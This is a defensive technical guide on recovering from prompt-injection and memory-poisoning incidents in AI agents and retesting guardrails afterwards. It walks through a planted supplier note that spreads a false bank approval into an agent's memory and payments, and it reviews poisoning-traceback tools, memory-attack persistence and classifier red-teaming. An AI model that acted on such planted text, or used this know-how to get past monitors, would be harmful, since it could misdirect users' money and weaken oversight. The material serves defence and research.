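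The saved copy belongs outside any folder or index that agents search. Otherwise, an agent helping with the investigation could retrieve the planted text and act on it.

### Four scopes of quarantine

| Scope | Evidence that justifies it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | A replay or trace ties the bad action to a few lines, and someone trustworthy wrote the rest | Those lines, perhaps including an invoice total |
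| Session | The agent kept working after it read the suspect text, and nobody can tell which of its plans the text shaped | Unfinished work, and anything the user explained only in that conversation |
| Stored memory | The memory's recorded sources include the suspect text, or the agent wrote it after reading that text | Preferences and facts that the agent would have to learn again |
| Source or index | One account planted several documents, or nobody knows how many there are | Every genuine document in it |

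Quarantining a single passage removes the least text. Most tracing tools identify only whole passages or documents, but *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces poison to the exact characters, which could save more of the surrounding text. AgentSentry's cleaning also works at this scale, though it would leave a forged account number in place. If a stranger wrote the whole document, the remaining lines should be trusted no more than the ones removed.

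Quarantining a source can do more damage than the attack, so a person should decide whether to do it. An agent that loses access to current contracts, for example, may use old ones. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't establish the extent of an incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Automatically quarantining whole sources would also make it easy for attackers to cause disruption, since one crude injection could take a shared folder offline.

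### A supplier note that spread

On Monday, an agent reads a note in a supplier's folder. The note falsely says that the supplier has a new bank account, ending in 97, and that finance has approved the change. The agent summarises the folder, using the note and a genuine contract with 30-day payment terms. When the session ends, the agent's memory system condenses the summary to one line: "Finance approved account 97 for this supplier."

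In a new session on Tuesday, the agent retrieves that line, reads a genuine invoice for $480, and drafts a payment to account 97. The payment software finds no approval record and raises an alarm. A clerk traces the claim to the note and deletes it.

| Item | Made from | After the clerk deletes the note | After a full clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | – | Gone | In quarantine |
| Summary | Note and contract | Still contains the false approval | Rebuilt from the contract |
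| Memory | Summary | Still contains the false approval | In quarantine |
| Draft payment | Memory and invoice | Still pays account 97 | Cancelled, then redrafted from the invoice and the vendor record |

Deleting the note removed the only item an investigator could have recognised as foreign. The false approval now appears only in the agent's own words, and the next agent to read the summary or memory has no reason to reject it.

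*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) deletes a source record, confirms that it is gone, and tests whether a model can recover the information from an earlier summary. Deleting the record leaves the summary untouched because the summary is a separate object. The benchmark also includes a wider deletion that uses provenance to remove every summary whose recorded sources include the deleted record, then rebuilds each one from any remaining sources.

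In the supplier case, a single search for items that cite the note would find only the summary, so the software has to search in rounds. It starts with a set that contains only the note. In each round, it adds every item that lists a member of the set as a source, and it stops when a round adds nothing. The first round adds the summary, the second adds the memory and the third adds the draft payment.

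This works only if the software recorded each item's sources when it created the item. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026), the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. Without such records, the clerk can search for the account number but would miss a memory that reads "Finance is happy with the supplier's new bank details". Treating everything the agent wrote after it opened the note as suspect is safer, but it also flags a good deal of unrelated work.

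Some copies are out of reach of a rollback, so if the agent emailed the summary to a colleague, someone has to tell the colleague. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, measures a rollback's completeness over the derived items that investigators have discovered, so a clean-up can be 100% complete while an undiscovered copy remains in use.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

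The clerk could find the note because the memory named an account and an approval. Sometimes the only evidence is a wrong answer, and the document behind it is one of millions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics for this problem:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.
2. The software retrieves the five documents most relevant to the question.
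3. A language model reads each document on its own and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
4. The software removes the documents that the model flags and retrieves replacements, until it has five that the model considers harmless.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of documents correctly across three attacks and three question sets. It missed at most 3.2% of planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless ones. These results depend on accurate user reports, because the judge does not check whether documents are true. If a user reported a supplier's genuine new account as an error, RAGForensics would probably flag the notice announcing it.

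The same group later tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make the system refuse to answer (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the planted documents on two question sets. After the clean-up, the attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time across five question sets. The researchers think instructions in the planted documents misled the judge.

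Their replacement, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It ranks the documents by relevance, gives them to the model in batches, and stops when half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Each one gets three scores:

- how similar it is to the question, as the search software measures it
- how well a small model can predict the question after reading the document
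- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the document and the question

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the documents into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless documents, and no more than 1% of attacks succeeded after the flagged documents were removed. Tracing one answer took about two seconds. But because it always forms two groups, it will flag some documents even when the model simply made a mistake, so investigators need other evidence that a document caused the wrong answer.

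Both systems judge whether a document leads to the wrong answer on its own, which is a problem when several documents act together. Suppose one planted document claims that the supplier now banks through its parent company, and another gives the parent's account as 97. Neither leads to the wrong payment alone. These invented RAGOrigin scores show what could happen:

| Document | Similarity | Predicts question | Predicts wrong answer | Average |
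|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notice that gives account 97 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| One of the two partial documents | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Genuine invoice | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The partial document scores almost the same as the invoice. Leave-one-out scoring would catch this pair unless the attacker planted extra copies of each document.

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) showed that attacks of this general kind can work. The study spread each false claim over five documents of about 120 words, with roughly 24 words in each supporting the claim. Across 108 configurations, retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Poisoning both databases in a two-database system instead of just one raised it by 11 points. The study didn't test tracing tools. One of the five documents supports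 the claim more openly than the others, so a tool that checks each document separately might remove only that one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest asking the question again after the clean-up. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is unreliable because poisoned documents the tool missed would produce the same result, as they did in the four attacks above. Before ruling out an attack, an investigator could remove documents in groups, by author or upload date, and ask again.

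Both tools also depend on someone noticing the wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* avoids this by identifying the attacker's answer from the documents themselves, and reports better and faster detection than RAGForensics.

### How long poisoned memories last

Agents readily store planted claims. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (*Hidden in Memory*, 2026) tried to plant false memories about the user through documents and web pages, and GPT-5.5 stored them up to 99.8% of the time. When an assistant later retrieved one, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

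In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of a planted instruction over many sessions. They put the instruction in one tool result during an agent's first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Each later session started afresh, so the instruction could return only through memory. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, after an automated process had refined the planted text for each system.

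| Memory system | Later tasks where the agent retrieved poison | Later tasks where it carried out the attacker's goal | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% | 37% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% | 52% |

The last column matters most for a clean-up. Later copies appear when, for example, an agent acts on the planted instruction and its memory system records the action. Once these copies existed, deleting only the first session's entries would have left poison in 37–63% of the poisoned retrievals.

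Longer runs mixed different kinds of work over up to 60 sessions, and the effect faded with four of the systems. But with Letta, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta supplies a core block of memory in every session.

A memory store that already held about 50 harmless conversations gave more protection. The agent carried out the attacker's goal on at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Even so, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora. These figures are based on sessions, so the number of days the poison lasts depends on how often people use the agent.

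### Cleaning a memory store

Removing a poisoned memory usually restores the agent's behaviour if the defender knows which memory is poisoned. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the known poisoned entry and reran the retrieval. The agent's behaviour recovered in more than 90% of affected cases at all three levels of difficulty.

Removing the poison without losing anything else is harder. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as successful only if the poison is gone and the harmless memories remain. Repairs met both conditions in 56.1% of cases. More of the failures came from losing harmless memories than from leaving poison behind.

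*memorywire* (2026) combines these aims in one score:

score = 2·E·U / (E + U) × R

E is the share of poison removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures how well the store resists the poison's return. A procedure that removes 80% of the poison, keeps 90% of the useful memory and lets no poison return scores 0.85. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero.

The best of seven procedures deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. Like every other automatic procedure that didn't destroy the store, it failed on poison inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. The winning tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. The score is a rough guide at best, because the test used only 30 poisoned entries and the paper reporting it also proposes the winning tool.

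Deleting by source would work in the supplier case only if the memory were labeled with the note's origin. The agent wrote the summary, and the memory system wrote the memory from it. If the software recorded the agent as the source, it would treat the false approval as trusted and keep it.

Marking a memory as invalid isn't enough either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the withdrawn policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems chose the unsafe action over 40% of the time.

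Those records were genuine policies, not planted text, but a quarantined memory could return in the same way. Applications normally pass the agent a memory's text without its "invalid" label, so the software has to check the label when it reads the memory and withhold the text if it is marked invalid. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps old versions for audits but excludes them from ordinary searches, which is close to what quarantine requires.

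If nobody can separate the poison from the rest, the defender can restore a backup. The backup must predate the planted text and have been kept where the agent couldn't access it. A backup from Tuesday, for example, would bring back a false memory planted on Monday. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), backups in protected storage restored the agent after all eight attacks tested, but an attack also destroyed backups that the agent could access. Each restore discarded the one legitimate update the researchers had added, and in real use the loss grows with the amount of work done since the backup.

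### Deciding whether the source may return

Before restoring the supplier's folder, someone should find out who wrote the note and how they got access, close that route, and check the folder for other documents from the same account. The system should also pass its guardrail tests more than once because, as Microsoft notes in its guidance on AI incidents, the same prompt may produce a different output next time.

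The note might be true. If the supplier confirms the new account when called at a phone number already on file, the clerk can update the vendor record and release the note. The claim that finance approved the change still needs a matching approval.

A public review site can't meet these conditions, since strangers can always write there. It can return from quarantine with less authority, so that an agent may report what reviewers claim but not take a payment address from the site.

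### Official guidance and the evidence for each step

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its framework on SP 800-61r3, the incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The guide groups the work under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Coalition adds AI-specific details. It puts containment and revoking leaked keys under Respond, and rolling back an agent's state and removing unsafe memory under Recover.

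The seven-step sequence differs from the framework mainly in its first step, which is to hold the action before making forensic copies. Otherwise, a payment could go through while a large database is still being copied, and holding the action destroys no evidence.

The framework's playbook for memory attacks has no separate step for finding summaries or drafts that came from the poisoned memory. It also lets responders relabel a bad memory instead of deleting it, but relabelling does little if the retrieval software ignores the label.

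| Step | The Coalition's guidance | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | Disable tools and tighten authorisation | Good: tests of gates that block unauthorised calls |
| Save state and logs | Make forensic copies before containment | None found; professional judgement |
| Suspend credentials | Revoke leaked keys | Limited: a small test with attacking agents, not hijacked assistants |
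| Isolate the text | Quarantine the source, session or memory | Good for cleaning text within a task; little for whole sources |
| Find derived items | Trace the activity through logs | Partial: later copies are common, and tests of recorded sources use simple summaries |
| Restart clean | Restore a safe snapshot | Partial: eight attacks with protected backups |
| Return the source | Restore in phases, with approval and closer monitoring | None found; professional judgement |

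Research on recovery is still limited. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Later benchmarks such as *MemSecBench* have started to measure memory repair, but the order of the seven steps is still based on professional judgement.

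## Re-running guardrail tests before work resumes

Once the forged supplier note is in quarantine, the agent pays the right account again, even if nobody has repaired the check that should have stopped the bad payment. Testing the check requires an attempted bad payment, so testers have to restore the note in a copy of the system with a simulated payment tool.

In the supplier case, the payment software caught the false approval. Suppose it had instead accepted the line in the agent's memory as proof of approval and paid $480 to account 97, and a developer had then changed the software to require an approval record. The retest would have to show that the software now blocks payments without that record and still allows payment of genuine invoices.

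### What to run

1. The original event, replayed from the saved state.
2. Close variants, each of which changes one detail, such as the supplier or the channel that the note arrives through.
3. Unseen attacks, which the developer who made the repair has never had access to.
4. Harmless tasks that use the same tools, such as paying a genuine invoice from the same folder.

The results mean little unless the tests run under three conditions:

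| Test | Planted text present, old check | Planted text removed, old check | Planted text restored, repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original event | Money goes to account 97 | Money goes to the account on file | Software blocks the payment to 97 |
| Variants and unseen attacks | Some succeed | Nothing to block | Few or none succeed |
| Harmless payments | Most go through | Most go through | As many go through as before |

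Only a run with the poisoned text restored tests the repair, because a broken check and a working one give the same result when the text is removed. Testers should restore the poisoned summary and memory too, since the agent acted on the memory and never reread the note. If the bad payment doesn't recur with the old check, the test isn't reproducing the event, and a later pass doesn't show that the repair works. A run with the text removed is still useful for checking the clean-up, because if the agent still pays account 97, a copy of the false claim has survived.

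### Variants and unseen attacks

A repair can block the event that prompted it and little else. *P2Patch* (2026) tested this in ordinary software by attacking each automatic patch again after it had blocked the original exploit. In two out of five runs, the new attack bypassed the patch. A system that stopped testing once the original exploit was blocked would have accepted all 41 of those patches.

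Changing one detail at a time shows what a repair depends on. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical planted text in either a tool's output or its description, with everything else unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal 8.8% of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, 35 swapped places in the safety ranking. Most models were less erratic. For the median model, testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. But a defender can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, and some defences that worked on outputs left models much more exposed through descriptions.

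*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found across ten defences that fixed attack sets tend to overstate security. The unseen attacks therefore need to include some that people or software developed against the repaired system. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes a workable way to do this. Testers developed attacks on a random subset of office tasks and measured them on the rest. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest standard one.

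A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) ran an automated attack search that made no progress against most combinations of model and defence, but rightly does not treat this as evidence of robustness, since the search may have been poor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends first measuring how often the attack procedure succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable. The old payment check would serve as that system here.

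Suppose a search gets past the broken check in 90% of attempts and a sound one in 10%. A failed search is then nine times as likely if the check is sound as if it is broken. If the search instead gets past sound checks 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely, which is hardly evidence that the check is sound. Kaur counts a whole search as one trial, however many messages the attacker tried, because each message builds on the last.

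Any attack that succeeds belongs in the permanent test set. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building such sets from incidents and failed stress tests. Some evidence suggests that old attacks stay useful for testing. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 82 attacks by searching against particular versions of an agent's defences. When they replayed these against four other versions, 43 worked on all four.

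### Harmless tasks

The same study re-ran published defences on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini and printed the raw counts. These are some of them:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed (of 60) | Attacked tasks completed (of 560) | Attacks that succeeded (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MELON | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| ActGuard | 24 | 138 | 10 |
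| Version found by the search | 28 | 219 | 17 |

A retest that counted only attacks would pass CaMeL, MELON and AgentWatcher. To avoid this problem, the researchers' search doesn't build the next version from any candidate that falls below a minimum level of completed tasks, however secure it is. The quickest way to stop a bad payment is to stop nearly all payments, so a team repairing a guardrail under pressure could use the same rule.

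Wang and colleagues, who developed ActGuard, reported that the agent completed almost as many tasks under attack as it did otherwise. ActGuard's row shows that in the re-run, the agent completed 40% of harmless tasks but only 24.6% of attacked ones. A team that adopts a published defence therefore needs to measure task completion on its own system.

### The Apollo exercise

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot test of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

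Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic repaired the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project it was protecting. Finally, Apollo tested the repaired classifier on a held-out set that Anthropic never had access to.

On the held-out set, according to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. To see how the figures fit, take 1,000 attacks and assume that the 12% also held for the held-out set, for which Anthropic gives no separate rate:

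| Before the repair | Caught afterwards | Missed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 880 caught | 862 | 18 |
| 120 missed | 60 | 60 |

The repaired classifier misses 78 attacks, or 7.8%, which is about what one would expect given the rounding.

The 60 new catches are the best evidence that the repair works, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to attacks it had never seen. The 18 new misses are attacks that the old classifier would have stopped, and they matter because the fall in the overall rate hides them. If most of them were data thefts, an organisation that worries mainly about data theft might be worse off after the repair, and it would only find out by comparing the verdicts case by case.

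This trade-off also gets worse as a classifier improves. A repair that catches half of the missed attacks but loses 2% of the existing catches reduces total misses only if the classifier was missing more than about 3.8% of attacks before. At a starting miss rate of 2%, the same repair would gain 10 catches per 1,000 attacks and lose about 20.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. A language model can give different verdicts on the same action, so it might catch an attack on a second try that it missed on the first, even without a repair. Running the old classifier twice on the same attacks would show how many verdicts change by chance. Anthropic's account doesn't include such a comparison, nor does it give the rate of harmless actions blocked before and after the repair. That rate matters because a stricter classifier would catch more attacks but also block more harmless actions. For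 Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues at least published an approval rate for real actions alongside the catch rates for dangerous ones.

The held-out set can also test only one repair. If Anthropic studied the remaining misses and fixed them, Apollo would need a new set to test those fixes.

### What zero failures can show

When a retest ends with no successful attacks, the question is how high the true success rate could still be. If each independent trial has probability p of success, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

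p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With 720 trials it gives 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode had this result, with no successes in 720 attempts, but the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Repeating a scenario shows whether the agent handles it consistently but reveals little about scenarios outside the test. If each scenario counts as one observation, the upper bound on the success rate is 4.1%.

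The truth lies between the two and depends on how alike the repeats are. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. With ten repeats:

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
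| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The method is approximate, and Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model when the correlation is large. It also needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from 720 identical results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) estimates ρ by separating the variation between tasks from the variation between repeated runs of one task, which requires some failures. Testers could run the same scenarios on an unprotected agent and use the ρ estimated from those runs. Without a value for ρ, 4.1% is the safer figure to quote.

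NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance across the wider population of similar items. Which bound to use depends on which of these the defender wants to measure. The 0.42% applies to how often the same 72 attacks would succeed if someone ran them again, but a defender usually wants to know about attacks outside that set.

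Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, reported a zero in the more cautious way. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs under pressure to meet a target. The runs were 40 scenarios with two wordings each, so the researchers based the bound on 40 and got 8.81%. (They used a two-sided interval. The formula above gives 7.2%.)

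Even the cautious bound assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Less than a week after Anthropic published the zero result, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported that an agent in auto mode ran untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials. Those trials covered one scenario, so they don't contradict a bound of 4.1% on scenarios like the 72 tested. They do show that the bound offers little assurance against an attacker who needs only one scenario to work.

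The formula also gives the number of times to replay the original event. After ten clean replays of the supplier note, the attack could still succeed up to 26% of the time. Lowering that upper bound to below 5% takes 59 clean replays. Repetition also helps attackers. In NIST's hijacking tests, average success rose from 57% to 80% when testers tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once.

### When to test again

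An alarm isn't the only reason for a retest. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically after a change to the model, the prompts, the search ranking or much of the document collection. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adds changes to tools. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns when a new version of a monitor ships or when models become riskier. Together these suggest the following triggers:

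| Trigger | Run first |
|---|---|
| A tripwire event | The original event and its variants |
| A new model, or a change on the provider's side | All four groups |
| An edited prompt or file of standing instructions | Harmless tasks and saved attacks |
| A new tool or an edited tool description | Attacks that arrive through that tool, and harmless tasks that use it |
| A large import into the index, or a new ranking method | Harmless lookups, and the original event with its source restored |
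| A new classifier or threshold | Saved attacks, compared case by case with the old verdicts |

Like quarantine, a full retest can usually wait until a second check confirms the alarm, unless the alarm is as reliable as detecting a planted credential in outgoing data.

The evidence is strongest for model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a readout's alarm threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison, the threshold became too lax instead, and the rate fell by at least half. The AUROC, which most studies report, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons, because the new model had shifted all the scores without changing their order much.

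Using stored harmless prompts to reset the guardrail's threshold fixed the false positive rate. But when the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset guardrail flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The harmless examples used in a retest therefore need the same protection as the saved evidence, and none should come from a quarantined source.

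Newer models aren't reliably safer. Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found more rule-breaking in four of the newer models, although only two of the increases were clearly larger than chance would explain.

Customers can't see every change, so a small set of tests should also run on a schedule. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the interface that customers used. In the paper's own example, code from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weaker evidence because it could easily be random variation.

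### Release, limited release and suspension

Ordinary software tests pass or fail. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third verdict for agents, "inconclusive", for when the confidence interval is too wide to decide. The three verdicts correspond naturally to three decisions about a suspended agent. In this example, the organisation has decided beforehand to tolerate a success rate of at most 1% for unseen attacks:

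| Decision | Evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The repaired check blocks the original event and its variants in every run, the upper bound for unseen attacks is at most 1%, and harmless work stays above its minimum | Its normal work, starting with a small share of tasks |
| Limited release | No attack succeeds, but there are too few trials to bring the bound down to 1% | Read and draft, while a person approves each payment |
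| Continued suspension | The original event or a variant succeeds, harmless work falls below its minimum, or the attacker's access is still open | Nothing with outside effects |

If none of 100 independent unseen attacks succeeds, the bound is 3.0% and the payment agent gets a limited release. If none of 299 succeeds, it gets a full release. One success in 299 puts the bound at about 1.6%. The team should then fix the flaw that attack exploited and test the new repair on fresh attacks. Running more trials instead could meet the limit on paper, since one success in 473 is enough, but it would leave open a known way to move money.

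The limits should apply to groups of related cases as well as to the total. *CASPER* (2026) uses such groups because a single failure may be noise, while an overall average can hide a serious decline in one kind of task. Chishti and colleagues likewise set a separate threshold for each category of risk. For the payment agent, one group might be changes of bank details and another duplicate invoices. Each group needs enough trials of its own, or its result will be inconclusive.

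Re-running these tests can get expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in success takes about 100 runs per scenario, and that a complex run on a leading model costs $5–15. Testing 299 unseen attacks would then cost roughly $1,500–4,500. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs used simple tasks and cost $227 in total, or three cents each. Stopping a test as soon as the evidence was sufficient cut the number of runs by 78% in those experiments. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests spending according to risk, with strict release rules for high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that only read.

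After release, the operator can watch for problems that the tests missed. Trębacz and colleagues track how often Auto-review refuses actions, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. A sudden change in any of these would be a good reason to go back to limited release.

Some actions need more assurance than any practical test can provide. Showing that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the organisation needs that level of assurance for large transfers, it should require an approval record that ordinary code checks before every payment, and keep that requirement however well the agent does in the retest.
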